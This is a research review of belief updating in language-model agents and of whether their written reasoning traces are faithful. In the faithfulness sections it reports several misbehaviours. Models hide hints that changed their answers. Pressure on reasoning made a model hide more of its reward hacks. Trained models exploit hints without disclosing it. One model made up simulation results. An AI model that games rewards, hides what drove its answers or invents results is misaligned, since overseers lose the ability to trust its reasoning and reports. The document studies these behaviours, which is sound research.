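He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this drift into a number. They fit a straight line to many updates,

$$\Delta b = M b + c + \varepsilon$$

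where $b$ is the belief before the update and $\Delta b$ is the change. The slope $M$ is the Martingale score. In the first row of the table, the belief in barium starts at 80% and rises by 2.9 points on average, so the belief that the ion is something else starts at 20% and falls by 2.9 points. The slope is 5.7 points divided by 60, or about 0.10. In the last row it is about −0.15. A positive score indicates entrenchment, a negative one overreaction, and a rational agent scores zero.

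*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the same property to measure excess movement. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty is $b(1-b)$, which is highest at 50%. On average, a rational agent's movement equals the fall in its uncertainty, and excess movement is the first minus the second. In the paper's example, someone watches two coin tosses and wonders whether both will be heads. The belief starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty. A person who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain has positive excess movement, a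 sign of overreaction.

Where researchers can calculate the correct probabilities $p_i$, they can compare them directly with the model's probabilities $q_i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

is zero if the two agree and grows as they separate. After the red flame it is 0.62 for an agent that stays at 80% and 0.36 for one that falls to 4%. It shows how wrong a belief is, but not whether the agent moved too little or too much.

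The Martingale score and excess movement don't require likelihoods, but neither can show that an agent uses its evidence, because an agent that never changes its probabilities gets a perfect zero on both. Both measures also assume that the starting probabilities are right on average. If an agent assigns 95% to claims that are true 70% of the time, good evidence will tend to lower those probabilities, and the agent will appear to overreact even if it gives every result its proper weight.

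### Reasoning without new evidence

He and colleagues applied their score to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks: forecasting real events, judging contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicting whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step of the models' reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1.

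When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average slope per step of reasoning was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.037, beliefs of 80% and 20% move about two points further apart at each step, which adds up over a long chain of reasoning.

In forecasting, models with higher Martingale scores also made less accurate forecasts, so the drift was probably not just a suitable rise in confidence after a cautious first guess. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On their fitted line, the Brier score is slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale score of 0.04. They found no such relationship for paper decisions.

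Prompts made little difference. The average slope was 0.082 when the prompt told models to favour their first opinion, 0.072 when it told them to think critically and 0.075 with neither instruction. All three negative slopes came from the first of these prompts. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, the entrenchment disappeared. None of the 18 slopes differed reliably from zero, and 12 were negative.

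He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how models reason internally, not how they respond to outside evidence. The study is good evidence that a model's own arguments can make it more confident in its first answer, but it doesn't show how the same model would respond to a test result that contradicts that answer.

### Overreaction to experimental results

Akke and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, new data at every step. The models searched seven biochemical datasets for the best combination of ingredients or conditions. In one dataset, a model had to choose a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed five combinations and then received their measured results.

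The researchers varied how much prior knowledge the models could use. One prompt gave the real chemical names, a second replaced them with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept chemical descriptions, and a third hid the chemistry completely.

They estimated the model's beliefs in two ways on six of the datasets. For the stated belief, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model gave to each option, such as a particular ligand, being part of the best combination. They inferred the action belief from how often the option appeared in the proposed batch. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76 over 13,484 reasoning traces.

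The models overreacted on every dataset and with all three prompts. At every step, the Martingale score was negative and excess movement was positive. Action beliefs gave the same result as stated ones. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues interpret this to mean that the first data overwrote most of what the model had believed.

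Overconfidence and exploration could also explain some of the movement. Akke and colleagues suspect that the models, the judge or both were overconfident, and overconfident first beliefs would tend to fall back once data arrived. Exploration can look like a change of mind because a model that tries one ligand in this round and another in the next has a different action belief each time, even if its opinion of both is the same. The judge could often see the final picks when it estimated the stated beliefs, so the agreement between the two measures is less reassuring than it seems.

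### How measurement error imitates overreaction

Errors in measuring beliefs can make a rational agent seem to overreact. Suppose an agent's true belief stays at 60%, but the judge reads it as 70% at one step and 60% at the next. The belief seems to fall after the high reading. If the first reading is too low instead, the belief seems to rise. Both errors produce a negative slope.

Akke and colleagues worked out the size of this effect. Suppose that true beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and that each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A rational agent's real updates have no relation to its beliefs, so error alone determines the slope:

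$$M_{\text{measured}} = -\frac{0.1^2}{0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = -\frac{0.01}{0.05} = -0.2$$

This is more negative than the −0.15 of the agent that gave every flame twice its proper weight. Measurement error also inflates excess movement, because each measured change contains two errors. Together they add twice the error variance, or 0.02 per step in this example.

Their correction for the Martingale score uses the reading from one step earlier:

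$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\, b_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(b_t,\, b_{t-1})}$$

The change $\Delta b_t$ contains the errors in readings $t$ and $t+1$. The error in reading $t-1$ is unrelated to either, so it no longer creates a slope. On a simulated rational agent with noisy readings, the original formula gave −0.035 and the corrected one +0.002. Akke and colleagues report the overreaction that remained after they corrected both measures.

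The correction would make the entrenchment found by He and colleagues look stronger, because independent errors push the slope down and their measured slope was already positive. If errors made up 5% of the variation in measured beliefs, the average slope for forecasts would rise from 0.037 to about 0.09. But a judge may misread a model's style in the same way at every step. Such errors mostly cancel when one belief is subtracted from the next, so the original slope would need less correction. They would also violate the assumption in Akke and colleagues' formula that errors are independent.

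Earlier findings of overreaction are more vulnerable to random error. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than they expected in the forecasts of over three thousand people, and random error could have produced some of it. They argue that very large random errors may also be a departure from rational belief, since a person whose answers change for no reason isn't following Bayes' rule. But Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that people's wage expectations moved about five times as much as their falling uncertainty warranted, and simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain this.

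### When researchers can calculate the answer

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used invented protein classes, laboratory tests and the probabilities that connect them. A model received all these probabilities and the results of up to six experiments, and had to state the probability of each of eight classes. When models answered without reasoning, their probabilities differed widely from those calculated with Bayes' rule. Their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

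Modern models that reasoned before answering were almost exact, with a divergence close to zero. A harder version had no formula for the answer and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but, unable to run code, made up simulation results or used crude approximations. Once it had Python, it wrote a working simulation and its divergence fell close to zero. These models can therefore apply Bayes' rule when told how likely each result is under each hypothesis.

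Most real evidence doesn't come with such numbers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge the strength of such evidence. A typical hypothesis was that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model saw up to 16 published results from related experiments, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. The researchers knew the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

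The researchers compared the weight a model gave to each result with how much that result actually changed the odds that the hypothesis was true. A slope of 1 means the weights were right, and a lower slope means they were too large. Every model's slope was below 1. The lowest, 0.13, came from the open-weight Qwen3 answering without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also overreacted, even with high reasoning effort. The highest, 0.89, came from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on this kind of task. The models usually raised their probabilities after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones.

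Random variation in a model's answers would also lower this slope. If a model's answer varies between 60% and 70% more or less at random, some of its apparent updates are noise, and the average update will predict the truth less well. Because this variation is in the model's own answers and not in a judge's reading, a user should discount the updates whether the model answers erratically or consistently overestimates the strength of evidence, though the two problems need different remedies.

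In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 beliefs that an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, held about an opponent's cards in two-player poker with those calculated with Bayes' rule. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. It gave very weak hands a 17% probability, while the calculation gave 66%. The model seems to have changed its beliefs by roughly the same amount whatever the opponent did. An agent that does this overreacts to weak evidence and would underreact to sufficiently strong evidence.

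### The same evidence as a list and as a total

A probability doesn't reveal how easily new evidence will change it. An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 may both expect heads with a probability of 50%. If the next toss is heads, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. (This assumes that, before any tosses, they considered every possible bias of the coin equally likely.)

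Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much weight a model gives the evidence behind an existing belief when it sees new evidence. They showed nine open-weight models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the totals, followed by 16 new tosses. They then used the change in the model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses it treated the old evidence as equal to. The correct answer is 64 for both the list and the summary.

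Without reasoning, the list was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151. Larger models were no closer to 64 than small ones. Two wordings of the question also gave different results. One asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and the other asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads:

| Model | List: hundred tosses / next toss | Summary: hundred tosses / next toss |
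|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 / 53 | 128 / 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 / 28 | 151 / 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 / 27 | 9 / 25 |

Qwen3.8-27B overreacted to new tosses after seeing a list of earlier ones but was entrenched after seeing a summary of the same tosses, so a general tendency in one direction can't explain its errors. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. They then gave the old evidence the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses, whether it came as a list or a summary. Agents often work from condensed notes on earlier results, and these findings suggest that condensing the results can change how firmly an agent holds a conclusion.

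### How people weigh strong and weak signals

Psychologists long held that people generally react too little to evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) argue that this impression came from testing mostly strong evidence. They gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. Each possibility began with a 50% probability, so after a signal that is right 70% of the time, the possibility it favors should have a probability of 70%.

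People reacted too strongly to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and too weakly to more reliable ones. If $S$ is the natural logarithm of the odds that a signal is right, people behaved on average as if its strength were

$$\hat{S} = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

By this curve, a signal that is right 51% of the time moves people to about 52%, almost twice as far as it should. A signal that is right 90% of the time moves them only to about 83%, and one that is right 99% of the time only to about 94%. Augenblick and colleagues attribute this to people judging a signal's strength imprecisely, which makes them treat unusually weak or strong signals as closer to average than they are. They found the same pattern in sports betting and stock options, where prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little as it approached.

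The fixed-size updates in the poker study look like an extreme form of this pattern. The overreaction in the biology studies might be another example, because a few measurements from a large set of combinations are weak evidence about which one is best. But none of these studies varied the strength of the evidence as systematically as Augenblick and colleagues did, so nobody has shown whether current models start to underreact when the evidence is strong enough, or how strong it would have to be.

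Akke and colleagues cite *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that language models overreact to weak signals, but the paper's main results are more favourable to the models. Bini and colleagues gave models classic questions from psychology experiments, and three of the four large models gave mostly rational answers to the questions about beliefs. Smaller models did worse at forecasting a random series because they overestimated how long its latest values would persist.

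### Entrenchment and overreaction in different conditions

Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they know a lot about a subject and have no new data, and overreact when they know little and the data are weak. The studies differ in other ways as well:

| Study | What the models knew in advance | New evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | General knowledge | None beyond their own reasoning | Entrenchment |
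| Akke and colleagues | General chemistry, or almost nothing | A few measurements per round | Overreaction |
| Igoe and colleagues | General biology | Related experiments | Overreaction |
| Ilanyan and Jain | How poker works | The opponent's moves | Updates too large and badly matched to the evidence |
| Li and colleagues, no reasoning | Nothing about the coin | 16 tosses | Either, depending on the format |
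| Filbry and colleagues, with reasoning | Every likelihood | Invented test results | Close to Bayes' rule |

Prior knowledge alone doesn't determine whether a model overreacts or underreacts to evidence, because Akke and colleagues found overreaction whether or not the models could see the chemistry. But their models had only general knowledge. The researchers dropped a dataset that the models seemed to have memorised, which is where one would most expect a model to resist new data. Specific knowledge of the answer can make a model underreact in a way that general knowledge doesn't, as the familiar gene names did in Zhang and Li's edited datasets.

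Whether the model receives new evidence better explains the main disagreement. He et al. measured how a model's confidence changes as it keeps reasoning without new evidence, while Akke et al. measured how it changes when results arrive. The same model could show both patterns, growing steadily more confident in its guess until the first result arrives and then abandoning it too quickly.

An agent also has to understand a result before it can overreact to it. In Akke and colleagues' task, a high number meant a good combination. In Corral and the artificial-organism tasks, agents had to work out what a spectrum or a changed trait implied, and they often didn't. This could explain why studies of traces find that agents leave many results unused, while studies of probabilities find that agents update too much. In both cases, the agent has trouble judging how strongly a result supports one hypothesis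 over another.

In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had networks of GPT-OSS-120B agents identify a film from descriptive tags and each other's beliefs. The agents' beliefs closely followed a mathematical model that applied Bayes' rule to each new tag. But the likelihoods in that model came from asking GPT-OSS-120B what each tag suggested on its own, so the agents were consistent with their own view of the evidence, which could still have been wrong.

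### Whether agents act on the numbers they give

These measures matter less if a model states one probability and acts on another. The correlation of 0.76 between stated and action beliefs suggests a fairly close connection, but it was probably inflated because the judge saw the final picks. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the beliefs, was lower, at 0.55. In 35% of batches, the model didn't select an option that the judge had given the highest belief. The model may still have been acting consistently, since a good experimenter sometimes tests an option because little is known about it.

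References to exploration appeared in 92% of traces, and the models usually picked at least one of the options they had proposed to explore. But their stated intentions to explore did not correlate with how far their choices were from the combinations already tried. Their choices stayed close to those combinations. When Akke and colleagues removed the table of past results and gave models access to the data only through a statistical tool, the models' choices matched their stated intentions better.

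The way researchers ask for a probability also affects the answer. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events, such as whether a film would score at least 90% or at least 95% with critics. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, this happened in 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Gemma 4. So a probability from a separate chat may not be the one that guides an agent's run.

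Small models can give inconsistent answers to different questions about the same evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a list of 64 tosses strongly affected Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss but had almost no effect on its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred. The estimate alone would suggest that the model had ignored the list.

The clearest evidence of a gap between stating a belief and using it comes from Igoe and colleagues. Their specially trained model gave well-calibrated probabilities, but it was no better than models without that training at choosing the most useful experiment. They then took another version of the model, trained on the same data, and had a program use its probabilities to calculate which experiment should reduce uncertainty the most. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062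 when any model chose directly and 0.023 when the choice was random.

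## Whether the written trace shows what changed the answer

A trace records what a model wrote, and most of the studies so far treat that text as evidence of what changed the model's answer. Faithfulness is how well written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. When faithfulness is poor, a reader of traces can make two mistakes.

A reader can miss evidence that changed the answer because the trace doesn't mention it. Suppose a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question. When the question is asked again with a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, the model picks C. Its reasoning gives an argument from the subject matter and never mentions the professor. The agents that silently recovered from corrupted tool outputs may have done something similar.

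The other mistake is to credit a check or revision that had no effect. Suppose a model works out that 12 × 15 is 180 and then writes "let me check: 120 plus 60 is 180". A researcher changes the earlier result to 190, leaves the correct check in place and asks for the answer. If the model answers 190, the check did not affect its answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports real cases of checks that had no effect. Such checks make an agent look more careful than it is, and it looks more stubborn than it is when the trace omits a change it made.

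### Hints that change an answer

Researchers usually look for unmentioned influences by planting one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which, for example, the position of the right answers followed a pattern or an authority had endorsed one option. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

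In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and the models switched to that option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases it assessed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model.

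The way of counting also matters. Young's second method first searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor", and used a panel of three models only where it found none:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You previously chose this answer" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
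| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably large because models can mention a hint without relying on it. The word search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but they presented the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer in only about half of the cases.

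Some of the switches may have been unrelated to the hints. Young compared one run with the hint to one run without it, so a model whose answers vary between runs counts as influenced if it happens to switch to the hinted option. The weakest hint, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches after "you previously chose this answer" were also due to chance, and the models acknowledged no hint in those, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

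Hints are also an imperfect stand-in for tool results, because an agent has good reason to cite a tool result. Young mentions a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is worrying because a good tool result is more like a helpful hint. But if the model could have solved the puzzles without the helpful hints, they may not have influenced its answers, and it would have had no influence to acknowledge.

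*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option C more closely and find an argument that actually leads it to choose C. Its reasoning would then be accurate but incomplete. That may be enough for someone who wants to check the argument, but not for a researcher who wants to know which observation changed the answer.

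### Thoughts, hidden reasoning and summaries

"Written reasoning" can refer to several kinds of text. A ReAct thought is part of the model's ordinary output, written because the scaffold prompts the model for it. A reasoning model also writes a separate block of reasoning before it replies. Users can read that block in open-weight models, but several companies hide it and provide at most a summary. If a summary doesn't mention the red flame, the model may have ignored the flame, or the summary may have left it out.

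On a rough keyword count in Young's results, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning blocks but only 28.6% of their replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A reply that is little more than an answer letter has no room to mention the hint, so the gap may not support Young's description of models as suppressing what they know.

The hint experiments and the studies of activations and edited steps described below used the full reasoning, while Corral's labels come from ReAct traces. GPT-OSS-120B, one of Corral's three models, is a reasoning model, although Science News wrote that it remained to be seen how such models would do on Corral. If the model interpreted results in its reasoning block and the labelled traces contained only its ReAct thoughts, some judgments missing from its sparse graphs could be in text that the labeller never read.

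Hidden reasoning can also carry information from one step to the next. According to Google Cloud's documentation, developers using Gemini models must send back "thought signatures", which are encrypted records of the model's earlier reasoning. An agent could therefore use a conclusion from step 3 at step 10 without that conclusion ever appearing in the readable trace.

### Answers that researchers can read early

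Researchers who have a model's weights can study its activations as well as its text. Activations are the arrays of numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, and a probe is a small program that learns to predict something from them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B would finally choose, using activations from its reasoning so far. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same unfinished reasoning and judge whether the model had settled on an answer.

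On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before Gemini could. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe gave the model's final choice a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began and throughout it.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes instead began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and Gemini gained accuracy, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

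A probe might pick up information that the model has but isn't using, so the researchers also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The results were similar. Much of the later text was unnecessary for accuracy. On the recall questions, stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence cut 68% of the text and kept 97% of the accuracy. Even on the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence cut half the text and kept 97% of the accuracy.

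Boppana and colleagues then looked at stated changes of mind. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Gemini labelled 2.0% of the steps in these responses as backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in the others. The researchers conclude that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. That is too strong, because the steps still appeared in the consistently confident responses, at slightly less than half the rate found in the others.

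Some announced changes of mind match a real change. When asked about a line of Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% confidence in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the difference between the versions came up in its text, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. But the timing varied across the full set of responses. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a jump in the probe's confidence, but this didn't hold on the science questions, and GPT-OSS-120B's announcements tended to come before the jump. So an announced change of mind doesn't reliably show when the change happened.

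One decision an agent makes is whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict this decision from the model's activations, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activations to push the decision the other way reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model's reasoning often justified the new decision, so someone reading the trace would see reasons for a choice that the researchers had imposed.

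### Changing one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested whether individual steps matter by making small changes to the numbers in them. Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives its original final answer when the researchers ask for one immediately after step $s$. $C$ is the earlier reasoning as the model wrote it, and $s'$ and $C'$ are the altered versions. The score for a step is

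$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(s,C) - P(s',C)\big| + \big|P(s,C') - P(s',C')\big|\Big)$$

The second difference is needed because a correct check of a correct result shouldn't change the answer. In the multiplication example, if the earlier steps are intact, the model might be 98% likely to answer 180 whether or not the check is altered. If the earlier steps contain an error, it might be 50% likely to do so with the correct check and 10% likely with an altered one. The check then scores (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2, compared with zero for a check that the model ignores.

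On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

A step can get a low score and still contribute to the final answer, because a step that sets up a later calculation may not affect an answer the model has to give straight away. But Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, so few of those steps can have been essential.

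An agent's thought may affect its answer mainly through the tool calls that follow it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replace one thought with a contradictory one and rerun the agent from that point, so later steps, including tool calls, can also change.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks reasoning models may only be imitating what people say as they think. Science News reports that Kambhampati, in a lecture, compared this to making sounds of effort and announcing that you are done when a fitness trainer on the phone tells you to do ten crunches. Kambhampati's group and others have found that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach correct answers.

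The comparison fits the answer about the New World Order well, but less so tasks that a model can't do without writing. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built such a task in *Computation, Not Memory*. An agent has to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. It occasionally gets a message that a file's lock has been switched, without being told whether the file is now locked. It can always work this out from its full history, which stays in the prompt.

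Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the share fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%. For the larger Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the share from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. A row of dots as long as the reasoning didn't give the same benefit, and neither did an accurate table of the locks. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

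Mouseli and Moayedi also tested how agents respond to new evidence. They took 150 cases per model in which the agent had correctly noted the state of a lock, and then either announced that the lock had switched or didn't. They scored how much the announcement changed whether the agent moved the file, with 1 for always responding correctly and 0 for no net response. When the models had their notes but did no new reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11. When they reasoned again before acting, they scored 0.33 and 0.31.

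The reasoning was informative even when it was wrong. Qwen3-8B still moved a newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the same lock had switched before, and the agent concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. This suggested the agent was confusing the new announcement with an older one. To test this, the researchers numbered the announcements, and the errors fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh set of runs.

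So Kambhampati's trainer could have learned something by listening to these agents. A study of evidence uptake doesn't have to settle whether the text is real reasoning, as long as the text responds to the evidence and the action follows the text. But both models here are small, and a stronger one might keep track of a few locks without writing anything down. Boppana and colleagues found that the answers of larger models were readable earlier in their reasoning. A trace is therefore likely to be most informative when the task is hard for the model being tested, and a task that is hard for today's model may not be hard for the next one.

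### Rewarding traces that look well reasoned

Ríos-García and colleagues see training models on the quality of their reasoning as the remedy for the patterns in Corral's traces, but such training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its reward hacks at about the same rate.

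Rewarding good-looking text could go wrong in the same way. An agent could avoid Corral's label for evidence non-uptake by writing a sentence of interpretation after every observation. It could earn the label for refutation-driven revision by starting with a hypothesis it didn't favour and then replacing it. Its graphs would improve even if its answers depended no more on the evidence, and its traces would be harder for researchers to use.

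Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve the problem either. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### What a trace alone can support

Readers can trust parts of a trace even if they can't trust the model's account of its own reasoning. The scaffold records the tool calls and their results, so a reader can confirm that the flame test came back red and that the agent never repeated it and submitted barium. A reader can also check whether the written reasons support the answer, which they didn't for the isopropyl ester.

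It is much harder to tell from a trace whether a result affected the answer. Suppose that half of an agent's results affect its answer, and that it mentions 70% of those (about the average rate at which Young's models acknowledged hints) and 40% of the rest. If the agent doesn't mention a result, the probability that the result affected the answer falls from 50% to 33%. If the agent does mention it, the probability rises to 64%. These changes are informative, but too small to classify a single result with confidence.

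This uncertainty comes from not knowing how often agents mention the results they use and how often they mention the results they don't, so labelling more traces wouldn't remove it. A complete record of the reasoning wouldn't remove it either because, as Zhang and Li argued, two agents can produce the same trace and respond differently to other data. Researchers could estimate both rates on Corral's ion task by changing the colour of the flame and running the agent again. They would count how often the agent mentions the flame when the colour changes its answer, and how often it does so when the answer stays the same.

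## Experiments that try to make agents use their evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues write that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the failures they found in Corral's traces, and that developers will probably have to change how they train the models. If they are right, better prompts and record-keeping tools won't do much to fix the failures. But their evidence for this claim is weaker than their evidence that the failures exist, and a newer scaffold has made one of them less common.

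### What Corral shows about scaffolds

The claim rests partly on a statistical analysis in which the models' reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success and the scaffold for 1.5%. To measure ability, the researchers wrote diagnostic questions for each domain, some about facts and some about reasoning, and assumed that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

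$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. These abilities were then used, along with the domain, difficulty level, scaffold and length of the tool descriptions, to predict which tasks the agents would solve. The domain and difficulty level together accounted for another 30.1%.

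The analysis concerns solving tasks, not revising beliefs. It compares only two scaffolds, which run the same loop and differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. Finding that the choice between them hardly matters doesn't rule out that a very different scaffold would help. Averaging over models can also hide large effects, such as GPT-OSS solving none of the catalyst-surface tasks in one scaffold and all of them in the other. The labels for ignored evidence come only from ReAct traces, so they can't show that the patterns persist across scaffolds.

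The researchers also tried what they call an extreme form of scaffolding. They ran each task 15 times to collect successful and failed runs, then started new runs from partway through the old ones, replaying the earlier tool calls to restore the environment. When the task was to train a model that predicts material properties, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to beat the usual success rate. In ion identification, structure elucidation and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two of a successful run. Steps from failed runs made little difference.

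An agent that starts one step before the end of a successful run already has the decisive results, so an improvement there is unsurprising. The first two steps of an ion analysis, however, contain little evidence to use. The experiment shows that a good start isn't enough for an agent to succeed at a hard investigation. It doesn't test a scaffold that intervenes after each result to make the agent interpret it.

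### A registry for hypotheses

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold meant to make agents use their evidence. The agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent registry with a starting probability and a reason for it. It attaches each result to a hypothesis, records whether the result supports or refutes it, and enters a new probability. The agent can change the probability only if it certifies that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above and as refuted only at 20% or below, and it shelves hypotheses that it can't test further.

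The researchers gave GPT-5.5 open questions about which crystal structure a particular simulation model predicts for each compound in a family, and why. On one question, they compared three runs with the protocol to three runs of an agent that made plans, carried them out and revised them. Of the planning agent's classified steps, 83% were tests and none were belief updates. With the protocol, a belief update directly followed 78% of the steps that recorded evidence.

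Much of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted belief updates. When an agent with a registry attached a result and the registered probability changed, that automatically counted as an update. The planning agent had no registry, so its updates counted only if it described them in its own words. It may have changed its mind without saying so, as many agents did after receiving a corrupted tool output.

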